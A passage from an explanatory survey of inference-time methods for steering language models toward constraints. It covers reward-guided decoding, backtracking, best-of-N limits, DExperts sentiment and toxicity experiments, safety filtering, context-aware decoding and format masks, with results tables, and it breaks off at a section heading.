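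A reward model trained only on finished texts may give no useful guidance until the text is almost complete. Its training only requires the preferred answer in each pair to score higher, and doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished answers. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still assign arbitrary scores to unfinished texts. It could, for instance, give zero to every unfinished text and the correct score only at the end. A method such as ARGS, which adds these scores at every step, would then steer only the last token.

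The theorem shows the worst case that training permits, and real reward models do better. When Rashid and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to summarise Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average score that a reward model gave the summaries from −0.11 to 1.57, so the scores ARGS used for unfinished texts must have carried some information.

Rashid and colleagues also trained a reward model on unfinished texts. Each opening gets the label of its full answer, so the first 20 tokens of a preferred answer count as better than the first 20 tokens of the rejected one. With enough data, the scores reflect how likely an opening is to lead to a winning answer. But that likelihood is based on the answers in the training data, and a model that resists the constraint may continue the same opening quite differently. The method also does not reproduce the ideal distribution over finished texts, because doing so would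 require a sum over exponentially many continuations.

The new guide raised the average score for summaries to 2.36, slightly above the 2.2 that best-of-N achieved with ten drafts. The gain was much smaller in a dialogue task with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the average score was −0.88, compared with −0.97 for ARGS and −1.42 without guidance. Best-of-N, which judges finished answers, did far better there, with a score of 0.17. But generating ten drafts adds nine times the computation of a single answer, while the token-level guide, about a twentieth of the size of Llama 2, added roughly half the computation of a single answer.

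### Letting the program delete tokens

A late signal can still be useful if the program can undo its choices. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the last one at each step. It chooses at random in proportion to these weights:

weight of adding a token = model's probability of the token × guide's score for the longer text

weight of deleting the last token = guide's score for the current text

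In the three-letter example, VGB still adds "a" too often. But it also deletes the last letter about 51% of the time when it is an "a" and 49% of the time when it is a "b". In the long run, the two effects cancel.

The guide's errors on unfinished texts cancel because each link between a text and a version one token longer has the same weight in both directions. That weight is the model's probability of the longer text multiplied by the guide's score for it. A random walk with such symmetric weights spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, to the same text without its last token. Its share of the time therefore depends on its own probability and score, not on the guide's scores for the shorter texts leading to it. If the program checks finished texts exactly, earlier errors affect only how long the walk takes.

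Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can come as close as desired to exact conditioning if every score is within a fixed factor of its true value and the final check is exact. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square after a known refinement. Even with a perfect guide, the program deletes a token on about half its steps, so it is always slower than writing straight through, but it can be far faster than rejection sampling. In the three-letter example, p for a text of 100 letters is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

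If the final check is also unreliable, the guarantee is weaker. VGB still generates most of the wanted outputs, but their probabilities may be lower than ideal by a factor proportional to the output length. This guarantee requires the guide's errors to be small on average over the outputs the deployer wants.

### How backtracking performed in tests

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained small networks as guides for the three-letter task, with texts of 5 to 10 letters. VGB had a lower KL divergence from exact conditioning than token-by-token steering did, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when the guides were well trained, but could grow much faster when they were poorly trained.

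In a second task, ordinary training produced a late signal. The model wrote blocks of four or five bits, with the last bit of each block showing whether the number of 1s before it was odd. The constraint required every last bit to be 0. With ten blocks, p is 1/1,024. A network quickly learns to recognise a wrong last bit, but takes much longer to learn to predict one a step earlier, when the program can still avoid it. Until the network can make that prediction, steering without backtracking gets about half the blocks wrong. VGB found valid outputs faster, and its lead grew with the length of the text.

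The test closest to real resistance used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets, 80% of them square. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it openings of mostly round brackets, which it completed correctly only 1% to 10% of the time. They trained a guide for each of 12 such openings and checked the finished strings exactly. After the first rounds of training, VGB matched the opening-bracket positions produced by exact conditioning more closely than token-by-token steering did. VGB also needed fewer steps than rejection sampling.

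In another test, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths by about a quarter, but did not clearly improve the variety of the test cases or the types of data in them. The same model also wrote 32-token sentences without the letter e. For this task, VGB used a rule that detected the forbidden letter and a fixed estimate of how often the model would use it, instead of a trained guide. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the sentences more coherent than those produced with an ordinary mask.

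The experiments used small models and short texts, and the improvements mostly required extra computation. The version that Rohatgi and colleagues tested also stops at the first finished text it reaches. This shortcut saves time but can bias the result, and their proofs do not cover it.

### Rare constraints need more accurate guides

VGB's guarantees depend on the ratio between the guide's score and the true chance, but training usually minimises the squared difference. When p is small, the difference can be tiny even if the ratio is far from 1. For example, if a text must contain "amazing", a guide that gives every text a score of zero is off by only 0.0023 at the start, but it provides no help.

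Rohatgi and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which only one secret string is valid. Suppose it has 40 bits, and the guide returns zero for the first 20 bits and the exact chance after that. The guide's error is never more than about one in a million, because the true chance is no higher than that during the first half. But the guide gives no information about the first 20 bits, so any algorithm has to guess them, which takes hundreds of thousands of attempts on average.

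The accuracy a guide needs therefore depends on p. If its errors never exceed a fixed multiple of p, and the deployer knows p, adding that multiple of p to every score restores the weaker guarantee. For "amazing", with a multiple of 1, every score would have to be within 0.0023 of its true value. Low average error on the model's own texts isn't enough, because valid texts are so rare that the guide can misjudge them badly without raising the average much.

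### The coverage bound

Checking only finished texts avoids errors on unfinished ones, but the guide can still misjudge the final result. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much quality this must cost. They consider any method that draws outputs from the model and sees their probabilities and the guide's scores. The loss is the difference between the average true quality of the method's outputs and that of a target distribution. They prove that, in the worst case,

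loss ≥ 1/4 × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error of the guide)

The coverage coefficient measures how rare the wanted outputs are under the model. It is the average ratio of the target's probability to the model's, taken over outputs drawn from the target. A high coefficient means poor coverage. The mean squared error is an average over the model's own outputs. The bound applies to coefficients of 16 or more.

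For a yes-or-no constraint, the natural target is exact conditioning, where every ratio is 1/p, so the coverage coefficient is 1/p as well. If valid outputs count as 1 and invalid ones as 0, the loss is the share of outputs that are invalid. With p = 0.0023, the coefficient is 435, and the bound gives

| Root-mean-square error of the guide | Worst-case loss is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
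| 0.1 | 0.52 |

For any method, there is some combination of true quality and guide for which the loss is at least this large, but not every guide with an error of 0.1 fails half the time. For example, a guide that scores every valid output 0.9 and every invalid one 0.1 has an error of exactly 0.1, but it still ranks every valid output above every invalid one. Best-of-N with enough drafts would then almost always release a valid output.

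Another guide with the same error might give a score of 1 to every valid output and also to some invalid outputs that make up 1% of what the model writes. It would score the other 99% correctly. But valid outputs make up only 0.23% of what the model writes, so 81% of the outputs scored 1 would be invalid. If the guide were instead wrong about one output in 10,000, which corresponds to an error of 0.01, that share would be 4%. The same rate of false positives produces a larger share of invalid outputs among those scored 1 when valid outputs are rarer.

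### When more drafts make things worse

Drawing more drafts can even reduce quality if the guide's mistakes score higher than the valid outputs. Suppose valid outputs, with p = 0.0023, score 0.9, while one output in 10,000 is invalid and scores 1. All others score 0. The guide's root-mean-square error is about 0.01. Best-of-N would then release valid outputs at these rates:

| Drafts | Valid outputs |
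|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% |

At first, extra drafts help the program find a valid output. Later, they mostly help it find a mistake.

Huang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Their upper limit on the loss of best-of-N has one term that shrinks as N grows and another that grows with the square root of N times the guide's mean squared error. For yes-or-no constraints, a well-chosen N brings the loss close to the best that any method can guarantee. That N is somewhat larger than 1/p. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 2,000 for p = 0.0023 and an error of 0.01. For qualities that come in degrees, best-of-N can fall short of the best guarantee whatever N is. In either case, a deployer seldom knows the right N, which can differ between prompts.

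The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can count. It draws N drafts and sets a threshold from their scores. It never accepts a draft that scores below the threshold, and it accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate setting, β, controls how cautious the method is.

Suppose 99 drafts score 0.5 and one scores 1. Best-of-N always releases the top-scoring draft. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic method sets the threshold at 0.405 and releases that draft only about 6% of the time. This protects against a mistaken high score, but if the top-scoring draft is the only valid one, the method discards it 94% of the time. Lowering β to 0.005 makes the method choose the top-scoring draft every time. A deployer whose model strongly resists the constraint therefore needs a low β, which in turn requires a guide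 whose highest scores are reliable.

With the right β, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Its guarantee also doesn't weaken as N increases, so deployers can draw as many drafts as their compute budget allows. However, the right β depends on the coverage coefficient and the guide's error, which deployers usually don't know.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions using several small language models, with four reward models as guides. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew samples from them. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy relative to the unguided model, with a budget of 8,192 drafts. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. OASST was the smallest guide and ARMO-RM the largest.

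| Model and task | Guide | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest guide, best-of-N often made the answers worse than no guidance, and the pessimistic method usually prevented this. With better guides, best-of-N did about as well as the pessimistic method or better. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues reported results for its best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They found that the two methods performed similarly when N was well chosen, as their theory predicts for answers graded only as right or wrong.

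### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal distance

A deployer who can change the weights could instead train the model to score well with the same guide. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, do this while penalising KL divergence from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares how much PPO, GRPO and best-of-N each raise the guide's score for a given KL divergence.

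The KL divergence of best-of-N grows slowly with the number of drafts. If no two outputs have the same score, it is

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.8 for 16 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. Ties make it smaller. With a perfect yes-or-no guide, it approaches log(1/p) as N grows, the smallest distance at which every output can be valid.

To find the largest possible gain, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the distribution that gives the best trade-off between score and distance:

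ideal probability ∝ model's probability × exp(score / λ)

where a smaller λ allows a larger change. They show how to estimate both its average score and its KL divergence from the unsteered model's outputs, without training anything. They then tested a one-billion-parameter model on summaries and a seven-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 drafts, came close to the theoretical limit at every distance. PPO and GRPO remained well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

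Leaving the weights unchanged therefore doesn't necessarily worsen the trade-off between score and distance. But for every answer, best-of-N needs about 2.7 times as many drafts for each further unit of KL divergence, while a trained model writes only one.

The comparison also measures success by the guide's own score, so it cannot show which method produces better text when the guide is wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, in the ideal distribution, an error in the guide's score multiplies an output's weight by exp(error / λ). With λ = 1, an output whose score is one point too high gets 2.7 times the weight it should have. With λ = 0.1, which a deployer might choose to overcome strong resistance, the same output gets about 22,000 times the weight it should have.

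## Experiments on steering text against the pull of its prompt

A prompt can make a model resist a constraint that it would otherwise meet half the time. If the prompt sounds like a complaint, the model usually goes on complaining, and a guide that favours cheerful text has to overcome that tendency. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on prompts chosen for this property. Their underlying model, GPT-2 Large, is tiny by current standards (774 million parameters), but the test compares neutral and opposed prompts directly.

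### The DExperts sentiment test

Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings of 4 to 10 tokens from a collection of web pages. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each, and an automatic classifier labelled every continuation positive or negative. The researchers then selected 5,000 neutral prompts with 12 or 13 positive continuations, 2,500 negative prompts with none, and 2,500 positive prompts with 24 or 25.

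Each steering method then generated 25 continuations per prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and the same classifier counted the positive ones. The expert in DExperts was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on a few thousand positive film reviews, and the anti-expert was a copy trained on negative ones. The strength α was 3.2. The perplexities were computed with a larger version of GPT-2.

| Method | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
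|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50% | 0% | 29 |
| PPLM | 53% | 9% | 142 |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 58 |
| DExperts | 94% | 36% | 46 |
| Positive expert used alone | 80% | 44% | 64 |

DExperts almost always succeeded on neutral prompts but failed nearly two-thirds of the time on negative ones. PPLM, which was tested on only a tenth of the prompts because it is slow, barely shifted sentiment on neutral prompts. Its average perplexity is high because its text occasionally breaks down completely. Liu and colleagues report only one perplexity for each method and steering direction, so the figures don't show whether fluency suffered more after negative prompts than after neutral ones.

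Unsteered GPT-2 scores 0% because of how the prompts were selected. A prompt that GPT-2 continues positively 5% of the time still has a 28% chance of producing 25 negative continuations in a row, so GPT-2 would probably continue some of these prompts positively more often than the table suggests. Even so, GPT-2 produced no positive text in 25 drafts for any of them, while DExperts succeeded in more than a third of its drafts. On a prompt where DExperts succeeds 36% of the time, a program that checks each draft and redraws if it fails would need fewer than three drafts on average.

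Steering from positive to negative was easier. After positive prompts, DExperts made 64% of continuations negative at a perplexity of 46, compared with 60% at 84 for GeDi and 10% at 182 for PPLM. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse. The positive prompts were also slightly less extreme, since the selection allowed one negative continuation in 25.

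Human raters broadly agreed with the classifier. They compared pairs of continuations of positive prompts and judged DExperts better at producing negative text in 62% to 78% of comparisons with unsteered GPT-2, PPLM and two other methods. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. On negative prompts, raters preferred DExperts to every alternative. Their agreement is useful because the classifier and the experts were trained on the same collection of film reviews, so the classifier might have favoured text that sounded like a review. But the raters only compared methods with one another, so their judgements don't confirm the 36%.

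DExperts also requires far less computation than PPLM. A 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.33 with DExperts, 0.28 with GeDi and 25 with PPLM.

### Why the prompt wins so often

This is probably because DExperts can choose only among the tokens that remain after GPT-2's distribution is trimmed, which keeps the text fluent but limits control. Suppose the prompt is "The flood destroyed". The remaining tokens might be "the", "homes", "hundreds" and "much", none of which is positive. DExperts can't make the text positive until a phrase such as "but volunteers" becomes plausible, and a 20-token continuation may end before then.

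The positive expert used alone does not have this limit because it samples from its own distribution. It reached 44% after negative prompts, the best result in the table, but its perplexity was 64. Liu and colleagues observed that the experts tend to steer text towards films, whatever the prompt was about.

These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. In the reverse direction, the negative expert alone turned only 38% of continuations negative, compared with 64% for DExperts. Freedom to choose other tokens is therefore not enough, and amplifying the difference between the two experts must add something that neither has alone. The positive expert also failed more than half the time on negative prompts. It is conditioned on the same prompt as the underlying model, and training on a few thousand film reviews did not remove the tendency to continue in the same tone.

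Liu and colleagues also tested a version with only an anti-expert, using the underlying model in place of the expert. It made 61% of continuations positive after neutral prompts but only 4% after negative ones. Pushing a model away from gloomy words doesn't identify which cheerful words would fit. Enlarging the experts from 124 million to 774 million parameters raised the success rate on negative prompts only slightly, from 32% to 36%.

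### More strength, less fluency

The obvious remedy is to raise α. But because α is an exponent, a higher value increases the effect of the experts' mistaken preferences as well as their correct ones:

| α | Effect of a correct 3-to-1 preference | Effect of a mistaken 1.5-to-1 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| 3.2 | 34 times | 3.7 times |

At a setting of 3.2, the two experts can overturn the underlying model's 30-to-1 preference against the right word if together they favour that word by 3 to 1. But a chance difference between the experts now makes some unrelated word nearly four times as likely as it should be, and this can happen at every token.

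In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "Trust in automation can only evolve from", and steering towards negative sentiment at full strength gives "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent and artificial". The sentiment is clearly negative, but the sentence no longer makes sense, because trust doesn't evolve from bad thinking.

Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off between sentiment control and fluency on 1,000 neutral prompts, with values of α from −3.4 to 3.4. Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly together. They chose 3.2 because beyond it, each further loss of fluency produced a smaller gain in sentiment control. But DExperts already succeeded on 94% of neutral continuations, so there was little left to gain. A stronger setting might have been worth the loss of fluency on negative prompts, where DExperts succeeded 36% of the time, but the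 published curve doesn't cover those prompts.

Developers may also want weaker steering than the original experiments used. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of the DExperts work on toxic language, reduced α from 2.0 to 1.5 to make the text more natural.

A fixed α has another weakness, which *CoGate* (2026) identifies in several methods of this family. The control signal is a ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, so it doesn't measure how confident the expert is. A word given 60% by the expert and 20% by the anti-expert gets the same factor of 3 as a word given 0.03% and 0.01%, although the models make a clear prediction in the first case and may only be reflecting noise in the second.

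*ECO Decoding* (2025) adjusts the strength at every token instead. It sets the strength from the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the language model's and the classifier's predictions. In tests on everyday dialogue, adding this to FUDGE and two similar methods improved control and slowed generation very little. The speed test used a language model with only 176 million parameters. The task was to give replies a chosen emotion, which a conversation may or may not oppose.

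### Later methods on the same prompts

*Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) compares two newer methods with the published DExperts results. Both use rectification. For each possible next token, a guide estimates the chance that the finished text will be unwanted, and the program limits the token's probability to 1 minus that chance. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 but the guide estimates a 90% chance of unwanted text, the token's probability falls to at most 0.1 before rescaling. A token already below its limit keeps its probability.

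| Method | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, small experts | 95% | 32% | 42 |
| RECT | 93% | 52% | 47 |
| SF-GEN | 82% | 47% | 49 |

RECT uses a separate guide for each attribute. SF-GEN, which Cao and colleagues introduced, shares most of the guide between attributes, so a developer can add or remove an attribute without training a new network. Both did considerably better than DExperts on negative prompts, though their perplexity was modestly higher. Cao and colleagues attribute these results to the decoding rule, which acts mainly where a likely word leads to a bad ending.

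Some of SF-GEN's gain may have other causes. SF-GEN samples from GPT-2's 50 most likely tokens, which can keep more candidates than a top-p cut when the model is confident. Its guide also learned from GPT-2's continuations of other prompts in the same collection, labeled by the same classifier that scored the test, whereas the DExperts pair learned only from film reviews. Training on the same model's continuations of similar prompts gives a guide an advantage that a developer may not be able to reproduce for a new task.

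Changing the weights still worked much better. *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 Large on pairs of its own outputs to assign the unwanted text in each pair a lower probability than the wanted text. The tuned model continued 86% of the negative prompts positively, at a perplexity of 57, and 91% of the positive prompts negatively, at a perplexity of 51. Here too, the classifier that scored the outputs had also labelled the training data, which probably inflates these percentages.

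The gap between 36% and 86% is too large for that alone to explain. GPT-2 could evidently write positive continuations of these openings, so lack of ability doesn't explain the limits of DExperts. Not every change to the weights works, either. Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on the most positive 2% of a large collection of web pages, and the resulting model reached only 14% on negative prompts. CLICK did better because it trained directly on the contrast between wanted and unwanted outputs, including those to which GPT-2 itself gave higher probability.

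### Avoiding toxic language

DExperts became better known for reducing toxic language, where its results look much stronger. Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations from GPT-2 for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts, and an automated service scored the continuations for toxicity.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 52% | 25 |
| PPLM | 52% | 33 |
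| GeDi | 22% | 60 |
| DExperts | 13% | 32 |

Human raters found DExperts' output as fluent as unsteered GPT-2's, and they judged it less toxic more often than more toxic. The method worked about as well on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. With only about 650 comments to train each expert in the pair, it still reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

The toxicity test is far milder than the one with negative prompts. The 52% figure counts a prompt as a failure if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity rate of about 3% per continuation would produce that figure, so the model would already have met the constraint about 97% of the time. DExperts would have reduced the toxicity rate to about 0.5%. The guide only had to remove a few bad words from a distribution full of acceptable ones, which a method restricted to the model's own plausible tokens does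 well.

Cao and colleagues made the task harder by using 10,000 toxic prompts. For each prompt, they took the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged these scores across prompts. Steering still lowered the average, but it remained substantial even with the best method. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.66, PPLM 0.64, DExperts 0.38 and RECT 0.30. Perplexity rose from 26 to 42 with DExperts and to 53 with RECT.

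They also tested GPT4All-J, a six-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. Its average toxicity score was 0.69. An instruction not to write toxic text lowered it to 0.56, and SF-GEN lowered it to 0.34. Instructions have become much more effective since 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current chat models, but it shows that a guide can improve on what a model achieves with an instruction alone.

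Zheng and colleagues used conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies, with the 365-million-parameter BlenderBot as the underlying model. A version further trained on safe conversations gave at least one unsafe reply in 25 attempts for 45% of the prompts, compared with 30% for DExperts, 19% for GeDi and 8% for CLICK. But GeDi's replies became repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling to 0.15, against 0.44 for DExperts. This repetition matters because a model can score well on safety yet be of little use if it gives nearly the same harmless reply every time.

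### Steering a plan instead of single words

If a token-level guide can change a text's direction only at certain points, it may help to choose the direction before generating any text. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024) do this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it, in many small steps, into a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the whole continuation. At each step, a simple classifier nudges the numbers towards the wanted attribute. The language model then writes a continuation that matches them.

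This avoids a weakness of token-level steering, because later steps can correct an awkward adjustment before any word is fixed. The extra time is also spent on the start of the text, so the method took 7.4 times as long as plain GPT-2 for 32 tokens but only 1.7 times as long for 256. DExperts with large experts takes about 3.6 times as long as plain GPT-2.

A successor, STAR-LDM, combines the planner and the language model in one network. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), it had a better trade-off between control and fluency than DExperts when steering toward negative sentiment or lower toxicity. It could write text with almost no positive sentiment at a lower perplexity than unsteered GPT-2 Large.

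Both studies used neutral prompts, so they show that planning reduces the drawbacks of steering but not that it overcomes a prompt that opposes the constraint. The planner also bases its proposed meaning on the prompt, so a gloomy opening will presumably lead to gloomy plans. The language model must also be trained to follow plans, so a deployer cannot attach the method to an arbitrary finished model. STAR-LDM started from GPT-2 Large and trained on about 16 billion tokens. After that training, a new attribute requires only a small classifier.

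Neutral openings are common in other recent work. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports a better balance between positive sentiment and fluency than competing methods, but it tests on the short openings that Dathathri and colleagues used for PPLM. Phrases such as "The book" don't strongly favor positive or negative sentiment.

### Filtering unsafe answers

The problem is more practical in chat models, because users ask them for things they should not provide. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses three open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. Its guide is a small network that reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The program draws up to 40 candidates for each token from the model and takes the first whose estimate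 is above a threshold. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

Unlike a rule that multiplies every token's probability by a function of its score, the filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of accepted tokens. Many answers are therefore exactly what the model would have written without it. A developer chooses what share of safe answers the filter may alter, and a calibration procedure uses examples to set the threshold accordingly. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that includes many harmful requests. Another language model judged the answers.

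| Limit on safe answers disturbed | Harmless | Helpful | All 40 candidates failed | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 1.5% | 64% |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 4.5% | 44% |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 9.5% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 68% | 13% |

Without the filter, 84% of answers were harmless, so the strictest setting removed about three quarters of the harmful ones. Speed fell from 69 tokens per second at the mildest setting to 45 at the strictest. The margins of error are a few percentage points, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret, because Einbinder and colleagues told the judge to count any refusal as unhelpful, even when the user had asked how to commit a crime. Some of the fall therefore reflects the filter blocking help it was supposed to block.

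On average, these models resisted only mildly, since they already gave safe answers to between 76% and 86% of the prompts across three datasets. When the unsteered answer would have been unsafe, so that the guide had to change it, the new method performed about as well as its competitors. Its main advantage was that it interfered less with answers that would have been safe without steering.

The mathematics suggests what would happen with a strongly resistant model. With a perfect guide, the scores of the possible first tokens average out to p, the constraint probability. It follows that

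share of first tokens that pass ≤ p / threshold

If p is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5, tokens with a combined probability of at most 0.002 can pass. At least 92% of the time, all 40 candidates would then fail, and the program would have to use the best of the failing candidates. Einbinder and colleagues' guarantee assumes that some token always passes. They call this assumption mild as long as the threshold isn't too high for the model's actual chances of satisfying the constraint, but it is no longer mild when the model strongly resists.

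Their theoretical limit on needless interference weakens in the same way. For a single prompt and a perfect guide, it is

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ threshold / (1 − threshold) × (1 − p) / p

With a threshold of 0.5, this limit is 16% when p = 0.86 but 900% when p = 0.1, which is no limit. The calibration procedure can still control the average over many prompts, but if resistant prompts are common, it has to lower the threshold, which weakens the filter.

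Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the guide's estimates. Even when the noise was twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, 95% of answers on HH-RLHF were harmless, and the harmless share on the other two datasets fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. This suggests the method tolerates random errors, which tend to cancel out over a long answer. The test doesn't cover a guide that is consistently wrong about a certain kind of text, whose errors build up with length.

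The filter can also make individual answers worse. When asked how to make a pipe for smoking crack, one model explained that this was illegal and began to discourage it. With the filter on, the answer diverged after a few words, condemned drug use more strongly, and then gave an overview of how such a pipe is made. The guide probably rated the strongly disapproving opening as safe, and it could not predict that "However" would follow.

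### Overriding memorised answers

A model can resist a document as well as an attribute. If a user supplies a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may ignore the text and answer from memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding for this case. The program runs the same model twice at each step, with and without the document, and combines the results:

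score = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

This is the formula of the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, with the model's own memory as the anti-expert. That version did very badly on negative prompts, because pushing away from gloom supplied no alternative. Here the document supplies one. Suppose it states that a company is based in Lyon, while the model learned that it is in Paris:

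| | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the document | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Probability with the document | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Relative weight with α = 1 | 0.38 | 90 |

The document made Lyon 300 times as likely, but still not the most likely answer. The contrast amplifies that increase enough to put Lyon far ahead. Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose supporting documents had been altered to give a different answer. It nearly tripled how often LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer.

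The method can only amplify an influence that the document already has. If the document raised Lyon to just 0.01 and left Paris at 0.90, Paris would still lead by more than 8 to 1 at α = 1, and it would take α = 2 to put Lyon ahead. A high α is risky because the formula boosts words by the relative change in their probability. A stray word that the document raised from one in a million to one in a thousand would have a weight of 1 at α = 1, more than Paris.

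Strong contrast can also only distort the answer when the document and the model's memory agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets α at each token from the distance between the two distributions. α rises when they differ sharply and is close to zero when they are nearly the same, so that the model writes as usual. But this distance measures disagreement rather than resistance, so the method does nothing when the model ignores the document completely, because the two distributions are then identical.

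### Borrowing the effects of tuning

Proxy-tuning applies the DExperts formula to a broader goal. Its inventors, who include several of the researchers behind DExperts, wanted a large pretrained model to behave as if it had gone through the training that turns such a model into a chatbot. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), the expert is a small model after that training, and the anti-expert is the same small model before it:

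steered logits = large model's logits + (small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

With a pair of seven-billion-parameter models as the guide, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the version that Meta had tuned, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. For example, if the untuned model scored 20 on a test and the tuned one 70, the guided model would score 64.

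That is far better than the 36% on negative prompts, although the formula is nearly the same. One likely reason is that the guide was much better. It was a pair of capable models that differed by a large and varied course of training, rather than by a few thousand film reviews. Another likely reason is that the prompts did not oppose the goal. An untuned model often fails to answer a question properly because it continues the question as text, for example by adding more questions. Once the guide has started it on an answer, the model tends to continue that answer, which helps the guide.

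## Experiments on hard masks: formats, languages and banned words

A hard mask guarantees compliance unless generation reaches its token limit before the text is complete, whereas steering with a guide only makes compliance more likely. Experiments on masks therefore measure what the mask makes worse. Reddy and colleagues tested six open-weight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems. Each answer had to follow a strict format, such as a JSON object with a list of solution steps and then the final answer. They counted an answer as a success only if it was both valid in that format and correct.

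They compared masking from the first token with their own method, which lets the model write a draft freely before applying the mask. For 3(2x − 1) = 81, the model answered 27 when it had to start with the JSON punctuation. With a draft in view, it assigned a probability of nearly 1 to the correct answer, 14.

The table shows success rates on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems:

| Model size | Format requested in the prompt, no mask | Mask | Draft, then mask |
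|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5B | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 3B | 59.1% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 7B | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 8B | 76.8% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| 14B | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

Drafting helped at every model size. Averaged over four sets of problems, it raised the success rate from 32.9% to 43.5%. Prompting can also replace much of what the mask does. Without any mask, including three examples of the format in the prompt raised the 1.5B model from 13% to 48%, almost as high as with masking.

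The extra tokens in a draft don't fully explain its benefit. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, drafting still scored higher when both methods had the same total number of tokens, though for two of the three models tested the lead was under 4 points. A majority vote over 13 masked answers reached 73% on GSM8K, averaged over several models, while a single drafted answer reached 78%. Drafting added 13% to the running time of the 7B model on MATH500. The mask itself slowed the model much more in this test, to about ten times its unmasked running time.

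Filling in the format takes less ability than solving the problem. When the 7B model wrote the drafts and the 1.5B model turned them into JSON, the pair solved about 91% of the GSM8K problems, more than the 14B model did under a plain mask. But in four models tested on MATH500, the conversion turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong or invalid answers, even though the draft contained the solution. It almost never corrected a wrong draft.

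### Does the mask or the format cause the loss?

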